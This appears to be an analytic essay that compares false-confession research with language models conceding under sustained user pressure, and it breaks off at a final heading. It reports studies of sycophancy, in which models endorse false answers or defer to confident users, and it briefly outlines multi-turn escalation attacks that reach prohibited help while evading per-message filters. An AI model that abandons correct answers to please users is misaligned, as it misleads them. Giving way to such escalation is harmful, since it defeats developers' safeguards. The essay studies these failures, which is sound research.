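# Incremental Pressure on Language Models and the Lessons of False Confession Research

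## Background: false confessions and pressure across a conversation

In a false confession, someone admits or agrees that they committed a crime they did not commit. Police can obtain one through questioning alone, and psychologists have spent some forty years studying how. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a weakness that looks similar. Over a conversation, a model may abandon a correct answer because the user keeps disputing it, or provide help that it refused a few messages earlier. In both settings, gradual pressure moves one side away from a sound position. How much further the similarity goes is an empirical question, and understanding the evidence requires some knowledge of how police interrogations and chat software work.

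### What counts as a false confession, and how anyone can tell

Some people confess falsely without being pressured. After the 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's infant son, some 200 people volunteered confessions. Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a broad review of the research, that people who volunteer a false confession most often do so to protect the real culprit. Interrogation produces two other kinds. In a compliant confession, a suspect who still knows they are innocent gives in to end the pressure or gain something. In an internalized confession, a suspect confesses after coming to believe, at least for a time, that they may be guilty.

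Retracting a confession does not prove it false, since guilty people also retract theirs. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo, whose collection of 125 proven false confessions Kassin and colleagues draw on, found four ways a confession can be proven false. The first is that no crime took place. In 1819 a Vermont court sentenced the brothers Stephen and Jesse Boorn to death for killing their brother-in-law, and Stephen was waiting to hang when the supposed victim turned up alive in another state. The second is that the confessor could not physically have committed the crime, having been elsewhere. The third is that police catch the real offender, who has no connection to the confessor. The fourth is that a forensic test, usually of DNA, rules the confessor out.

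All four rely on evidence from outside the confession, which matters because false confessions are often detailed. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University has documented more than 100 false confessions by Americans whom DNA later cleared. Nearly all included details that prosecutors said only the culprit could have known. An innocent person can pick up such details from the questioning, which researchers call contamination. A confession can also outweigh better evidence. According to the Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States*, 23 of 104 people whose cases involved false confessions were convicted at trial despite existing DNA evidence in their favor.

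### How often they turn up among known wrongful convictions

The Innocence Project, a legal organization that uses DNA testing to reopen convictions, found false confessions in 29% of the first 375 DNA exonerations in the United States. The share is much lower in the National Registry of Exonerations, which covers all American exonerations since 1989. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 482 of 3,797 cases, or about 13%. The European Registry of Exonerations, which began in 2024, had 136 cases when Kassin and colleagues wrote, 37% of them with a false confession. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the registry had 144 cases, 51 of them (35%) with a false confession.

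Much of the spread comes from how people compiled the lists. The DNA figure includes cases in which only a co-defendant confessed and implicated the exoneree, while the National Registry figure covers only exonerees who themselves confessed. The mix of crimes also matters. Homicides make up over half of the European cases, and among homicide cases the shares rise to 61% in the DNA list, 23% in the National Registry and 52% in the European list. Schneider and colleagues also caution that all the founders of their registry specialize in false confessions, so they may have heard of more such cases.

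These numbers are shares of exonerations, so they don't measure how often interrogations end in false confessions. Nobody knows how many interrogations took place or how many of the suspects were innocent. Exoneration lists also miss most false confessions. Kassin and colleagues mention suspects whom police released before trial, people whose cases got no further scrutiny because they pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, employees who confessed to a store's own investigators, and prisoners whose doubtful confessions no court has reopened. An exoneration list alone also can't show what caused the error. De Beuf and Otgaar (2026), in *Convicting the Innocent in Belgium*, point out that most factors common in these cases are correlates. Showing that a tactic does harm requires an experiment or a comparison with cases that ended correctly.

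### The Reid technique

American police used to extract confessions by beating suspects with rubber hoses, isolating them and depriving them of sleep. In 1936 the Supreme Court, in *Brown v. Mississippi*, reversed the convictions of three Black men who had been beaten into confessing, and police departments turned to psychological methods. The most influential of these is the Reid technique, which John E. Reid developed with Fred Inbau in the 1940s. Hundreds of thousands of investigators have since trained in it.

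The Reid technique starts with an interview that is meant to be non-accusatory. *A Description of The Reid Technique*, by John E. Reid and Associates, explains that the investigator talks with the suspect about their background to learn how they normally behave, asks for their story, and includes questions meant to separate liars from truth-tellers. One such question is what should happen to whoever committed the crime. The firm expects a truthful person to name a harsh punishment and a deceptive one to hedge. The investigator then uses the answers, the suspect's manner and the case evidence to decide whether to interrogate.

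That decision matters a great deal, and part of its basis is poor. People judging lies from demeanor are right about 54% of the time on average, barely better than chance, and Kassin and colleagues find no significant improvement from training or experience. The firm objects that the student volunteers in these studies had nothing at stake and that the researchers ignored its rules for reading behavior. The complaint about stakes is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that investigators who follow the rules do better.

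The investigator begins the interrogation by stating that the suspect did it. When the suspect denies this, the investigator cuts off the denials and works through the objections, at times citing evidence of guilt. The investigator also delivers a sympathetic monologue, called the "theme", which offers the suspect a moral excuse, such as that the victim provoked it, a friend talked them into it, or anyone under that strain might have done the same. When the suspect grows passive, the investigator poses an "alternative question" to which either answer is an admission, such as whether the suspect planned the act or did it on impulse. The investigator then draws out the details and turns the spoken confession into a written or recorded statement. According to Kassin and colleagues, the sequence is meant to raise the suspect's anxiety about denying and lower their anxiety about confessing.

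John E. Reid and Associates rejects much of this criticism. It forbids promises of leniency, threats and very long sessions, tells investigators to hold back crime details so that they can test a confession against them, and blames false confessions on interrogators who break such rules. Its position on lying about evidence is less firm. Its 2025 fact sheet, *The Essential Elements of The Reid Technique*, advises a "general practice" of avoiding false claims about conclusive evidence, but also defends the legality of such claims under a 1969 Supreme Court ruling. The dispute is largely about the tactics these rules permit, which innocent suspects also face: a confident accusation, a refusal to accept denials, an excuse for the crime, and a question whose two answers both admit guilt.

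Presuming that a suspect is guilty can also make the suspect seem guilty. In a 2003 experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, some participants committed a mock crime and others did not, and a second group questioned them. Questioners whom the researchers had led to expect guilt asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession. This made their suspects sound more defensive, and people who later heard the tapes took that defensiveness for guilt, even when the suspects were innocent.

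### Diagnosticity

An interrogation method that gets many confessions may be a good method or a dangerous one, depending on who is confessing. Russano and colleagues (2005) call a procedure diagnostic when it increases true confessions while keeping false ones to a minimum. The usual measure, diagnosticity, is the rate of true confessions divided by the rate of false ones. Suppose a method draws confessions from 80 of every 100 guilty suspects and 20 of every 100 innocent ones:

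diagnosticity = 80% ÷ 20% = 4

A gentler method that obtained confessions from 60% of guilty people and 5% of innocent people would score 12, the ratio of the two rates. More guilty people would leave without confessing, but each confession would be three times as strong as evidence.

The probability that a given confession is true depends on both this ratio and the share of interrogated people who are guilty. With the method that scores 4, about 1 confession in 37 is false if nine in ten of the people interrogated are guilty, and 1 in 5 is false if only half are. A weak screening interview therefore raises the share of confessions that are false, even when the interrogation after it stays the same.

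Measuring diagnosticity requires knowing who is guilty, which researchers seldom know outside the laboratory. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, the protocol for a systematic review, notes that field studies can show how often a method gets a confession but cannot separate true confessions from false ones. The field therefore relies on experiments in which the researchers know what each participant did, although participants face much lower stakes than someone charged with murder.

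### How a conversation reaches a model

A chat model writes its reply a fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from the text before it. That text is the context: the developer's standing instructions, everything the user and the model have written so far, and the newest message. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that unfold over a conversation, set this out formally. Each reply is a random draw whose odds depend on the new message and the history; the message and the reply then join the history, and the next draw depends on the longer record. (They count a message and its reply together as one turn. Elsewhere a turn usually means either one alone.)

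Only the text of the conversation carries over from one reply to the next, along with any notes or summaries that the product adds to it. The model itself does not change. If a user makes the same claim five times, the model processes all five instances when it generates its next reply. If the model has conceded a point, the concession is also part of the text it uses to predict what comes next.

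Developers train models to refuse certain requests. People or other models compare possible replies, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. Testers also look for failures, which developers use for further training, and some products run separate filters while the model is in use. Training produces a strong tendency to refuse, but that tendency depends on context. A model that almost always refuses a request in the opening message may respond differently when the same request comes in the twentieth message.

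A model also has to take much of what users tell it on trust. It can look up a public fact if it has a search tool, but it usually cannot check whether a user is a nurse, whether a colleague approved the plan, or whether the test results the user describes exist.

### Three ways a model gives way

People use "giving in" for at least three different things that happen in conversations with models, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

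A user may press a false claim, either to test the model or because they are mistaken. The model gives the right answer, the user says it is wrong, and after a few rounds the model agrees. Researchers use "sycophancy" for the general habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. This case is the closest match to a false confession because the model ends up agreeing to something untrue, and the idea behind diagnosticity applies to it almost directly. An evaluation needs to measure both how often a model abandons correct answers and how often it abandons wrong ones when the user is right. With only the first measurement, a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly, even though it would be useless because users could never correct it.

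In multi-turn escalation, a user who wants help that the developer has prohibited works towards it over several turns instead of asking at once. The user knows where the conversation is heading, much as an interrogator does, and adjusts to each refusal. Li and colleagues stress that no single message need reveal the aim, so a filter that checks only the latest message can miss it. The exchange does not center on a disputed fact, and the model fails if it gives the prohibited help, even if everything it says is true.

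A model's judgment can also drift when nobody intends it or applies pressure. Someone might discuss a business plan with a model for an afternoon, with each reply building on the last, until the model's appraisal is far more favorable than anything it would have said at the start. This kind of drift is hard to measure because there is no wrong answer or forbidden output to look for. Researchers have to compare the late reply with what the same model would write about the same plan in a fresh conversation.

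The remedies also differ, and each has a drawback. Training a model to hold its position protects correct answers but can make it less likely to accept valid corrections. Treating requests that build step by step as suspicious would catch some attackers, but also many people who are just working through a problem in the normal order.

Interrogation research describes four mechanisms to compare with these cases. Minimization means excusing the act or making it seem less serious, so that the consequences of admitting it seem lighter. Incremental commitment, also called the foot-in-the-door effect, means getting a small concession first so that a larger one becomes more likely. Fatigue weakens resistance as questioning continues. In a false evidence ploy, the interrogator tells the suspect that proof of guilt exists when it does not, and this works on someone who is alone with an authority figure.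 Kassin and colleagues add a risk specific to innocent people, who may sign a confession because they trust that the truth will come out later. This risk has no obvious counterpart in a machine.

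## Giving in while knowing better, and being convinced

A compliant confession and an internalized one can look identical in writing, but suspects need different protection against each. Less pressure would help a suspect who only wants to go home, while one who has begun to doubt their own innocence needs accurate information about the evidence.

### Compliant and internalized confessions

Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman introduced the standard classification in 1985, dividing false confessions into voluntary, compliant and internalized ones. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* traces a rough version of the scheme to the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg, and notes that the last two types were originally called "coerced-compliant" and "coerced-internalized". Kassin and Wrightsman drew on conformity research, which separates two reasons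 for going along with other people. As *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) explains, people under normative influence go along because they want acceptance or fear rejection, while people under informational influence treat what others say as evidence and may come to believe it.

Compliance is the easier kind to understand. The suspect accepts distant consequences in exchange for immediate relief, which Kassin and colleagues note can be as small as some sleep, a phone call, or a chance to feed a drug habit. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations and immediately retracted their confessions. They were still convicted, and were exonerated 13 years later. Quick retractions are expected in cases of compliance, since the reason for confessing disappears along with the pressure.

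Kassin and Wrightsman described internalization using a case that shows how hard it can be to classify. In 1973 Peter Reilly, an 18-year-old in Connecticut, found his mother beaten to death. Police questioned him for hours and told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test could not be wrong. "This test is giving me doubts right now," he said. Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Later still he described a vivid memory of slashing his mother's throat with a razor, which he had never done. A court convicted him, but he was released and exonerated soon afterwards.

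*The Decision to Confess Falsely* (Ofshe and Leo, 1997) quotes more of the same transcript. At one point Reilly believed he had done it but could not remember "doing the things that happened". Seventy pages later, he was "sure by what you've shown me that I did it" but still unsure how.

Ofshe and Leo prefer the word "persuaded" because of passages like these. They argue that the suspect concludes he more likely than not committed the crime, though he has no memory of it, and that "internalized" is too strong a word for such a tentative belief. The interrogator first presents evidence that sounds conclusive but conflicts with what the suspect remembers, then offers a reason for the missing memory, such as an alcoholic blackout or repression. Once the suspect accepts that he could have forgotten the crime, he has only the supposed evidence to reason from. Ofshe and Leo see his uncertainty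 in phrases such as "I must have" and "I probably did", which compliant confessors don't use in the same way.

Police in Goshen, Indiana, interrogated Edgar Garrett for fourteen hours about his missing daughter. He told them he "must have just left her there", but a few pages later in the transcript he said he did not know if he had done any of it. By the end he had signed four increasingly detailed statements about killing her, in which he said he had clubbed her. When her body turned up weeks later, it had 34 stab wounds and no significant head injury.

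The word "persuaded" doesn't fit every case, though. In Iceland in the 1970s, five suspects in two presumed murders made internalized confessions that lasted from a month to several years. In Nebraska, DNA cleared the Beatrice Six after 20 years, but two of them still had vivid "memories" of the killing.

No single label fits Reilly's whole interrogation. He ended with a false memory, but for much of it he was reasoning fairly well from the false premise that the test he failed could not be wrong. If that had been true, failing it would have been strong evidence against him. Someone who read only the words "I did it" could not tell whether he was giving in, drawing an inference or remembering.

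### Yielding and shifting

The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson built a test of how people respond to leading questions and pressure, described in *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni, 2026). The examiner reads out a short story and asks the person to recall it. About 40 to 50 minutes later, the examiner asks 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. The Yield score is the number of false suggestions the person accepts. The examiner then tells the person that they made several mistakes and should try to do better, and asks all 20 questions again. The Shift score is the number of answers that change. Hein, Scheuble and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale*, tested 560 students and found that Yield and Shift behave as separate traits.

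The correlations that Gudjonsson and colleagues found among 229 Italian adults only partly support the idea that Yield measures persuasion and Shift measures compliance. Yield rose with memory distrust, a person's belief that they tend to remember things that never happened (r = 0.34), while Shift did not (r = 0.10, which could be chance). That fits the idea. But scores on a questionnaire about compliance, the habit of going along with others to please them or avoid conflict, correlated more strongly with Yield (0.25) than with Shift (0.17), and most strongly with Yield on the second round of questions, after the criticism (0.35).

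Poor memory contributes to both. People who recalled less of the story scored higher on Yield and on Shift. In *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, a cut-off on the recall score correctly classified 83% of high and low Yield scorers.

Testing people again after a delay separates the two processes better. Gudjonsson and colleagues asked volunteers to recall the story again a week later and counted how many of the suggested details they included. This count was unrelated to compliance (r = −0.03) but correlated with memory distrust (r = 0.33). Presumably people who had only been agreeable dropped the false details once nobody was pressing them. The effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people, and the volunteers had nothing at stake.

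### Pressing a claim on eight models

A large experiment on current language models makes a related distinction between giving up an answer the model could work out and following the user on a question it could not work out. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put the same 200 questions to eight models from eight developers, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each conversation had four turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply. The first message only asked the question. In the next three, the user pushed the same answer, more bluntly each time. If the question had a right answer, the user pushed a wrong one.

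Each question was asked under 13 conditions. In one, the user only repeated the claim. In eight, the user added a bad argument, such as claiming to be an expert or falsely saying that the model had already agreed. In the other four, the user expressed feelings, such as joy or despair.

Two other models, Claude-Opus-5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, graded each reply by recording which answer it committed to. Yang and colleagues set aside conversations in which the first reply already matched what the user was about to claim. Adoption is the share of the remaining conversations whose final reply endorsed the user's answer, counting only replies on which both graders agreed. Three people also labeled 120 replies on which the graders agreed, and their majority label matched the graders' label for 118.

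Adoption depended overwhelmingly on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | What the user might press | Adoption, eight models together | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored facts, checkable in one step | Water boils at 110°C | 1.3% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| Shallow logic puzzles | An answer that one clue rules out | 6.4% | 0.0% to 20.0% |
| Deep logic puzzles | An answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to rule out | 29.7% | 10.5% to 57.8% |
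| Quantities nobody has established | An exact number of stars in a galaxy | 8.0% | 0.0% to 35.6% |
| Contested policy | One side of the abortion debate | 13.1% | 0.4% to 51.4% |
| Personal choices | A warm bath tonight, not a slow walk | 77.0% | 38.6% to 99.5% |

The 77.0% is less alarming than it sounds because the questions offered two reasonable options. Telling someone who clearly wants a bath to have one is hardly a failure of judgment. The puzzles are more informative.

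Yang and colleagues measure how hard a claim about a puzzle is to verify by the smallest number of clues that together rule it out, which they computed with constraint-solving software. Each of twelve puzzles had a shallow and a deep question about the same clues, so the questions differed only in how hard the user's answer was to check. All eight models gave in more often on the deep questions. Together, the models adopted the user's answer 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough to rule it out and 48.0% of the time when it took twelve or sixteen.

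Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Eight simultaneous equations with eight unknowns take a lot of work to solve, but substituting the user's numbers into almost any one of them exposes a false solution. With reasoning off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna solved none of the equation problems, yet it ended up endorsing the user's solution in only 1.2% of conversations.

That last figure understates how often GPT-5.6-Luna gave in, because adoption counts only the final reply. The model endorsed the false solution at some point in 27.6% of those conversations. The gap was wider on deep puzzles, where it endorsed the false solution at some point in 59.8% of conversations but in the final reply in only 12.5%. Ofshe and Leo point out that police usually consider a case solved once they have a confession and tend to disbelieve a retraction, so the higher figures are arguably the right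 ones to compare with interrogation. Across the eight models, only 23% of withdrawn concessions on questions with a right answer restored that answer.

### Flip and deference

A model that gives up a correct answer may not have had the knowledge to solve the puzzle. Yang and colleagues tested this by checking how often the model correctly answered the same puzzle in the other twelve conditions, before any pressure began. They classed a puzzle as solvable for that model if it was right at least 80% of the time and unsolvable if it was right 20% of the time or less, and they excluded everything in between. They call giving in on a solvable puzzle a flip and giving in on an unsolvable one deference. On deep puzzles, models flipped in 3.5% of conversations (11 of 310) and deferred in 35.5% (114 of 321).

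When a model happened to start with the right answer to a puzzle it usually got wrong, it gave in 38.6% of the time, about as often as models that had been wrong about such puzzles from the start (34.7%). There were only 70 of these lucky guesses, and two models account for most of the concessions. Still, the result suggests that having given the right answer does little to keep a model from giving in if it can't check that answer. A study that assumes a model knew every correct answer it abandoned will therefore overcount the cases of giving in while knowing better.

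Yang and colleagues also ran Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna at maximum reasoning, a setting that lets a model work at length before replying. Adoption on deep puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero for Claude-Sonnet-5 and from 12.5% to zero for GPT-5.6-Luna. Claude-Sonnet-5 also went from solving 69.9% of the puzzles at the outset to solving all those it finished within the length limit, and GPT-5.6-Luna went from 24.4% to 98.1%.

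This is good news for anyone using these models on problems of that difficulty. But deference requires a puzzle that the model cannot solve, and hardly any remained at this setting, so we can't infer from the zero whether a reasoning model would still follow a confident user on a problem beyond its abilities. On personal choices, which reasoning cannot settle, Claude-Sonnet-5's adoption fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, while GPT-5.6-Luna's fell only from 91.0% to 89.6%.

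### Why the tactic hardly mattered

For a reader who knows interrogation research, the oddest result is how little the user's tactics mattered. Plain repetition led to adoption in 15.0% of conversations, emotional appeals in 13.2% and bad arguments in 12.9%. The most effective tactic was claiming that everyone else agreed, at 17.4%, and the least effective was an ultimatum telling the model that it either agreed or didn't care about helping, at 9.1%.

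Yang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict which conversations would end in adoption. Its fit scored 0.523, where 0 is no better than guessing the average. Leaving out the kind of question lowered the score by 0.485, leaving out which language model was answering by 0.139, and leaving out the tactic by 0.009.

These results don't show that manipulation fails on models. The user's wording grew more direct, but the claim never changed. A user who said in the second message that water boils at 110°C still said 110°C in the fourth. The user also never won a small concession and built on it, a tactic that a persuasion study by Meincke and colleagues does test. Yang and colleagues wrote every user message in advance, so the user could not adapt to a refusal as an interrogator would.

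The design may also explain why 84.0% of the adoptions that lasted to the final reply first appeared after the first push, since the later pushes added little that was new. The models were also never asked about their own conduct, whereas auditors who draw false admissions from models do ask about it.

### Whether the two pairs of categories match

Yang and colleagues compare informational influence to giving in when uncertain, and normative influence to giving in despite knowing the answer. Kassin and Wrightsman based their types of false confession on the same distinction, so flips may seem equivalent to compliance, and deference to internalization.

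The two schemes use different criteria, since a flip is defined by what the model can do in other conversations and a compliant confession by what the suspect believes while making it. Reilly was in a position to know that he had not killed his mother, so the rule for models would count his confession as a flip, even though he was persuaded. Gudjonsson and colleagues describe two kinds of people who come to distrust their memory this deeply. Some have a gap in their memory, from drink or amnesia, and others have a sound memory that the questioning undermines. A model that defers on a puzzle it can't solve resembles the suspect with a gap. The rule for models would group suspects like Reilly with everyone who was only complying.

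Deference need not involve conviction, either. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, how confident it was in each of several rival answers to a question, one at a time. The answers were mutually exclusive, so the confidences should have totaled at most 100%. They often totaled more, and the totals were higher on average for questions the model got wrong. This resembles the link between poor recall and Yield. It also suggests testing for conviction by checking whether the model would have agreed with whichever answer the user named. A person convinced of one answer rejects the others, so a model that would have accepted any of them has not been convinced of a particular one.

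### What evidence from inside a model would have to show

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly models held an answer by comparing the probability a model gave its own choice with the probability it gave the answer the user would name. Evidence should dislodge a loosely held answer more easily than a firm one. But when the user replied by naming a different answer, several models gave up nearly all of their firmest answers too, which Yao and colleagues interpret as compliance.

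That reading is reasonable but not secure, since Reilly was presumably quite firm at the start too. The models were also small, and they answered with a single letter, which left no room to check anything. That may be why they gave up firmly held answers much more often than the models in Yang and colleagues' experiment changed their answers.

Yao and colleagues also found something like the split between Yield and Shift. Base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, already leaned towards a claim placed alongside the question, and gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. But they mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Every assistant version gave in to such objections more often than the base model it came from.

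Reading a belief out of a model is harder. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity and predicts, say, whether its answer is correct. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained one on models' opening answers and then kept it fixed while the user replied. If the probe tracked truth, its score should rise only when the answer became correct. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score also rose when the model stuck to a wrong answer, so the probe seemed to track persistence. On four of the five other models, even that pattern did not hold on new questions. Three other measures of confidence, including the model's stated certainty, gave results that differed from the probe's and from one another's on the same conversations. A researcher's conclusion about whether a model "knew better" can therefore depend on the measure used.

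*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers a more promising lead. When a user states an opinion, it enters the computation before the model retrieves an answer and biases the retrieval, which looks a little like persuasion. When a user only expresses doubt, different components suppress the original correct answer and promote another, which looks more like compliance because the answer was already there.

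The search for a general internal signal of giving in has had mixed results. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found no usable signal. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports one that appears only in models above a certain size. It also warns against grouping models that merely drop their old answer with models that switch to a new one, because this can reverse the result of a comparison. The difference is much like the one between Reilly's "doubts" and his "I did it."

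To call a concession compliant, researchers would need to show that the right answer was still available inside the model as it wrote the wrong one. That would take a signal that keeps tracking correctness when the answer changes, and evidence that blocking the effect of the user's pressure brings the right answer back. To call a concession internalized, they would need to show that the model also uses the false answer elsewhere, for example in a later calculation that depends on it and that the user has shown no interest in. Gudjonsson's one-week delay, which separates compliance from internalization well in people, has no direct equivalent for models, because a new conversation normally starts without the false claim.

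## Minimization: making the act sound less serious

Minimization can make it easier for a suspect to confess by making the act sound less serious. The interrogator doesn't have to press harder or cast doubt on the suspect's memory.

### Sympathy, excuses and hints

At their mildest, investigators only offer sympathy, such as by saying that anyone would have struggled in the suspect's position. They may go further and offer a moral excuse that places the blame elsewhere. Kassin and colleagues quote a script for workplace theft in which the investigator faults the company for paying too little to support a family. Investigators may also hint at lighter punishment, such as by saying that only honesty can help the suspect now. Richard Leo said in court testimony, quoted by John E. Reid and Associates, that interrogators sometimes portray the act as "not even criminal at all".

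Interrogators mix these forms, which makes them hard to study separately. *On the road (to admission)* (2019), an analysis of about 45 hours of recorded American interrogations, stresses how many different techniques the term "minimization" covers. In a survey of 631 North American investigators, respondents reported often using sympathy, justifications and excuses.

The Reid firm tries to separate excuses from hints about punishment. Its statement *Clarifying misinformation about TRT* (2012) says that excuses should reduce the moral seriousness of the crime "but not remove legal consequences", and the firm also bans promises of leniency, including implied ones. American courts have drawn a similar line, though not consistently. In 1897 the Supreme Court excluded confessions obtained by "any direct or implied promises, however slight". *Implied Promises in Police Interrogation* (Talbott,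 2026) finds that lower courts increasingly see no constitutional problem when police imply leniency without promising a particular outcome. The firm's distinction works only if people can hear that a crime was understandable without concluding that the punishment will be lighter.

### Promises nobody made

Listeners routinely infer more than a speaker says, and ordinary conversation depends on this. Psychologists call the inferred message a pragmatic implication. In one experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, people read that a burglar "goes to the house" and often remembered later that he had broken in.

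Kassin and McNall (1991), in *Police Interrogations and Confessions*, tested whether minimizing remarks work like explicit promises of leniency. They edited the transcript of a real murder suspect's interrogation so that the detective promised leniency, blamed the victim, or did neither. Each participant read one version and estimated the suspect's sentence. Those who read the victim-blaming version expected a lighter sentence than those who read the version with neither tactic, as if the detective had made an explicit promise. In another experiment, mock jurors discounted a confession that followed a threat of punishment but were more likely to convict when a confession followed minimization, so jurors may also overlook the pressure that minimization puts on a suspect.

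Timothy Luke and Fabiana Alceste (2020) found that forms of minimization differ in how they lower the sentence people expect. Palo Alto University's *Minimization techniques can maximize the chance of a coerced confession* summarizes their six experiments, in which 3,363 online participants read interrogation transcripts. Moral excuses made the crime seem less severe, which lowered the expected sentence by 0.34 standard deviations. The average person who read an excuse expected a lighter sentence than roughly 63% of those who did not.

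Appeals to honesty worked more like an offer. People who read them inferred that leniency would follow a confession, and 46% mistakenly thought the interrogator had promised it outright. Luke and Alceste took their example from the interrogation of Brendan Dassey, a Wisconsin schoolboy suspected of murder. Detectives told him that "the honest person is the one who's going to get the better deal". Shortly after agreeing to confess, Dassey asked whether he would be back at school in time for a project. Nobody has proved his confession false, but Kassin and colleagues list it among those that concern them most.

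Luke and Alceste also warned their readers about leniency, which corrected their expectations after a direct promise but not after minimization. This makes sense if an excuse works by making the crime seem less serious. People can decide to ignore a promise they have noticed, but those who have come to see the crime as less bad aren't relying on one.

Expected punishment may not explain everything, though. In *Pragmatic implication in the interrogation room*, people were about three times as likely to advise a suspect to confess when the interrogator explicitly mentioned or implied leniency. This was true of both adults and juveniles, but only the adults expected a lighter sentence. The juveniles rated the interrogator in those versions as fairer than the adults did, so trust may have mattered more to them. The participants in all these studies were judging someone else's situation and faced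 no consequences for advising a stranger to confess.

### The cheating experiment

In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) found an ethical way to accuse people of something they either had or had not deliberately done. They recruited 330 students for what looked like a study of decision making. Each student was paired with a partner secretly working for the researchers, and the two had to solve some logic problems together and others alone. In half the sessions, the partner asked for help with one of the problems meant to be solved alone, and most students gave it, which made them guilty of breaking the rules. In the other half, the partner never asked, so the student was innocent.

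An experimenter who did not know which had happened then came in and said the two had given the same wrong answer. He accused the student of sharing answers, said the professor in charge was upset and might treat it as cheating, and asked the student to sign a confession. If the student refused, he repeated the script up to three more times.

The researchers tested two tactics, minimization and a deal, using one on some students, both on others and neither on the rest. When minimizing, the experimenter expressed sympathy, offered excuses such as "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was", and suggested that signing was in the student's interest. When offering the deal, he said that a student who signed could settle the matter by returning for an extra session without credit, but that if the student refused, the professor would decide what to do.

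Diagnosticity was highest when the experimenter used neither tactic. The last column shows what the rates would mean if half of all suspects were innocent.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Diagnosticity | Share of confessions that would be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 46 ÷ 6 = 7.67 | 12% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 72 ÷ 14 = 5.14 | 16% |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 81 ÷ 18 = 4.50 | 18% |
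| Both | 87% | 43% | 87 ÷ 43 = 2.02 | 33% |

Minimization lowered diagnosticity about as much as the deal did, although American courts generally exclude confessions obtained by explicit deals and admit those obtained by minimization. It added 35 true confessions per 100 guilty students and 12 false confessions per 100 innocent students. Diagnosticity fell because the false confession rate tripled while the true confession rate less than doubled. Whether the extra true confessions justify the extra false ones depends on how many innocent people police interrogate, and on how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one stay silent.

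The exact ratios are uncertain because the groups were small. After exclusions, 296 students remained across eight groups, or about 37 in each, so a false confession rate of 6% means roughly two people. If one more innocent student had signed, the diagnosticity of using neither tactic would have been below 6. The difference between minimization's effect on the guilty and its effect on the innocent was also not statistically significant. The experiment shows more reliably that minimization raises both true and false confessions. It can't show which part of the tactic caused the increase, because the script combined sympathy and excuses with a hint that signing would benefit the student.

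The students also rated, from 0 to 10, how much pressure they had felt to sign. Among the innocent, the average was 5.2 with minimization and 3.5 without it. Among the guilty, minimization made no significant difference. Perhaps the guilty were relieved to be offered an excuse, while the innocent took it as a sign that the experimenter had already decided they did it.

### The pooled experiments

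Other experiments point the same way, with exceptions. *The type of interrogation likely to lead to false confessions* (Jarrett, 2008) describes one in which a computer crashed and the experimenter blamed innocent students for pressing a forbidden key. 43% of them signed a false confession. The rate was four times higher when the experimenter called it an accident and told the student not to worry than when he stressed how serious it was. Reassurance may lower people's guard. In a study that measured students' physical reactions to an accusation, stronger reactions seemed to help them resist confessing.

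Kassin and colleagues report pooled estimates from a meta-analysis by Mary Catlin and coauthors. Minimization multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.61 compared with direct questioning, in which the interviewer asks whether the person did it, and by 4.00 compared with information-gathering, in which the interviewer builds rapport and seeks a full account. These are ratios of odds, not rates. If 10 of 100 innocent people would confess under direct questioning, about 22 would confess under minimization. If 10 of 100 would confess under information-gathering, about 31 would.

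Both figures are less certain than they look. The finished review, *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin et al., 2024), found no significant difference between minimization and direct questioning. The comparison with information-gathering was significant, but the plausible range runs from about 1.2 to 12.5. That estimate is mostly indirect, meaning it links studies of minimization to studies of information-gathering through other methods that both sets tested. Only two studies compared the two methods directly. One found more false confessions with minimization, and the other found no significant difference. A dissertation that repeated the cheating setup also found that the interrogation approach had no significant effect on confessions.

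The evidence against accusatory interrogation as a whole is firmer. Catlin and colleagues found that its odds of producing a false confession were about three times those of direct questioning and more than four times those of information-gathering. The direct and indirect estimates agreed, but the pattern of results suggests that some studies with weak or null findings were never published. Minimization plausibly contributes to the harm, but nobody has measured its separate contribution precisely.

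### Whose hope is it?

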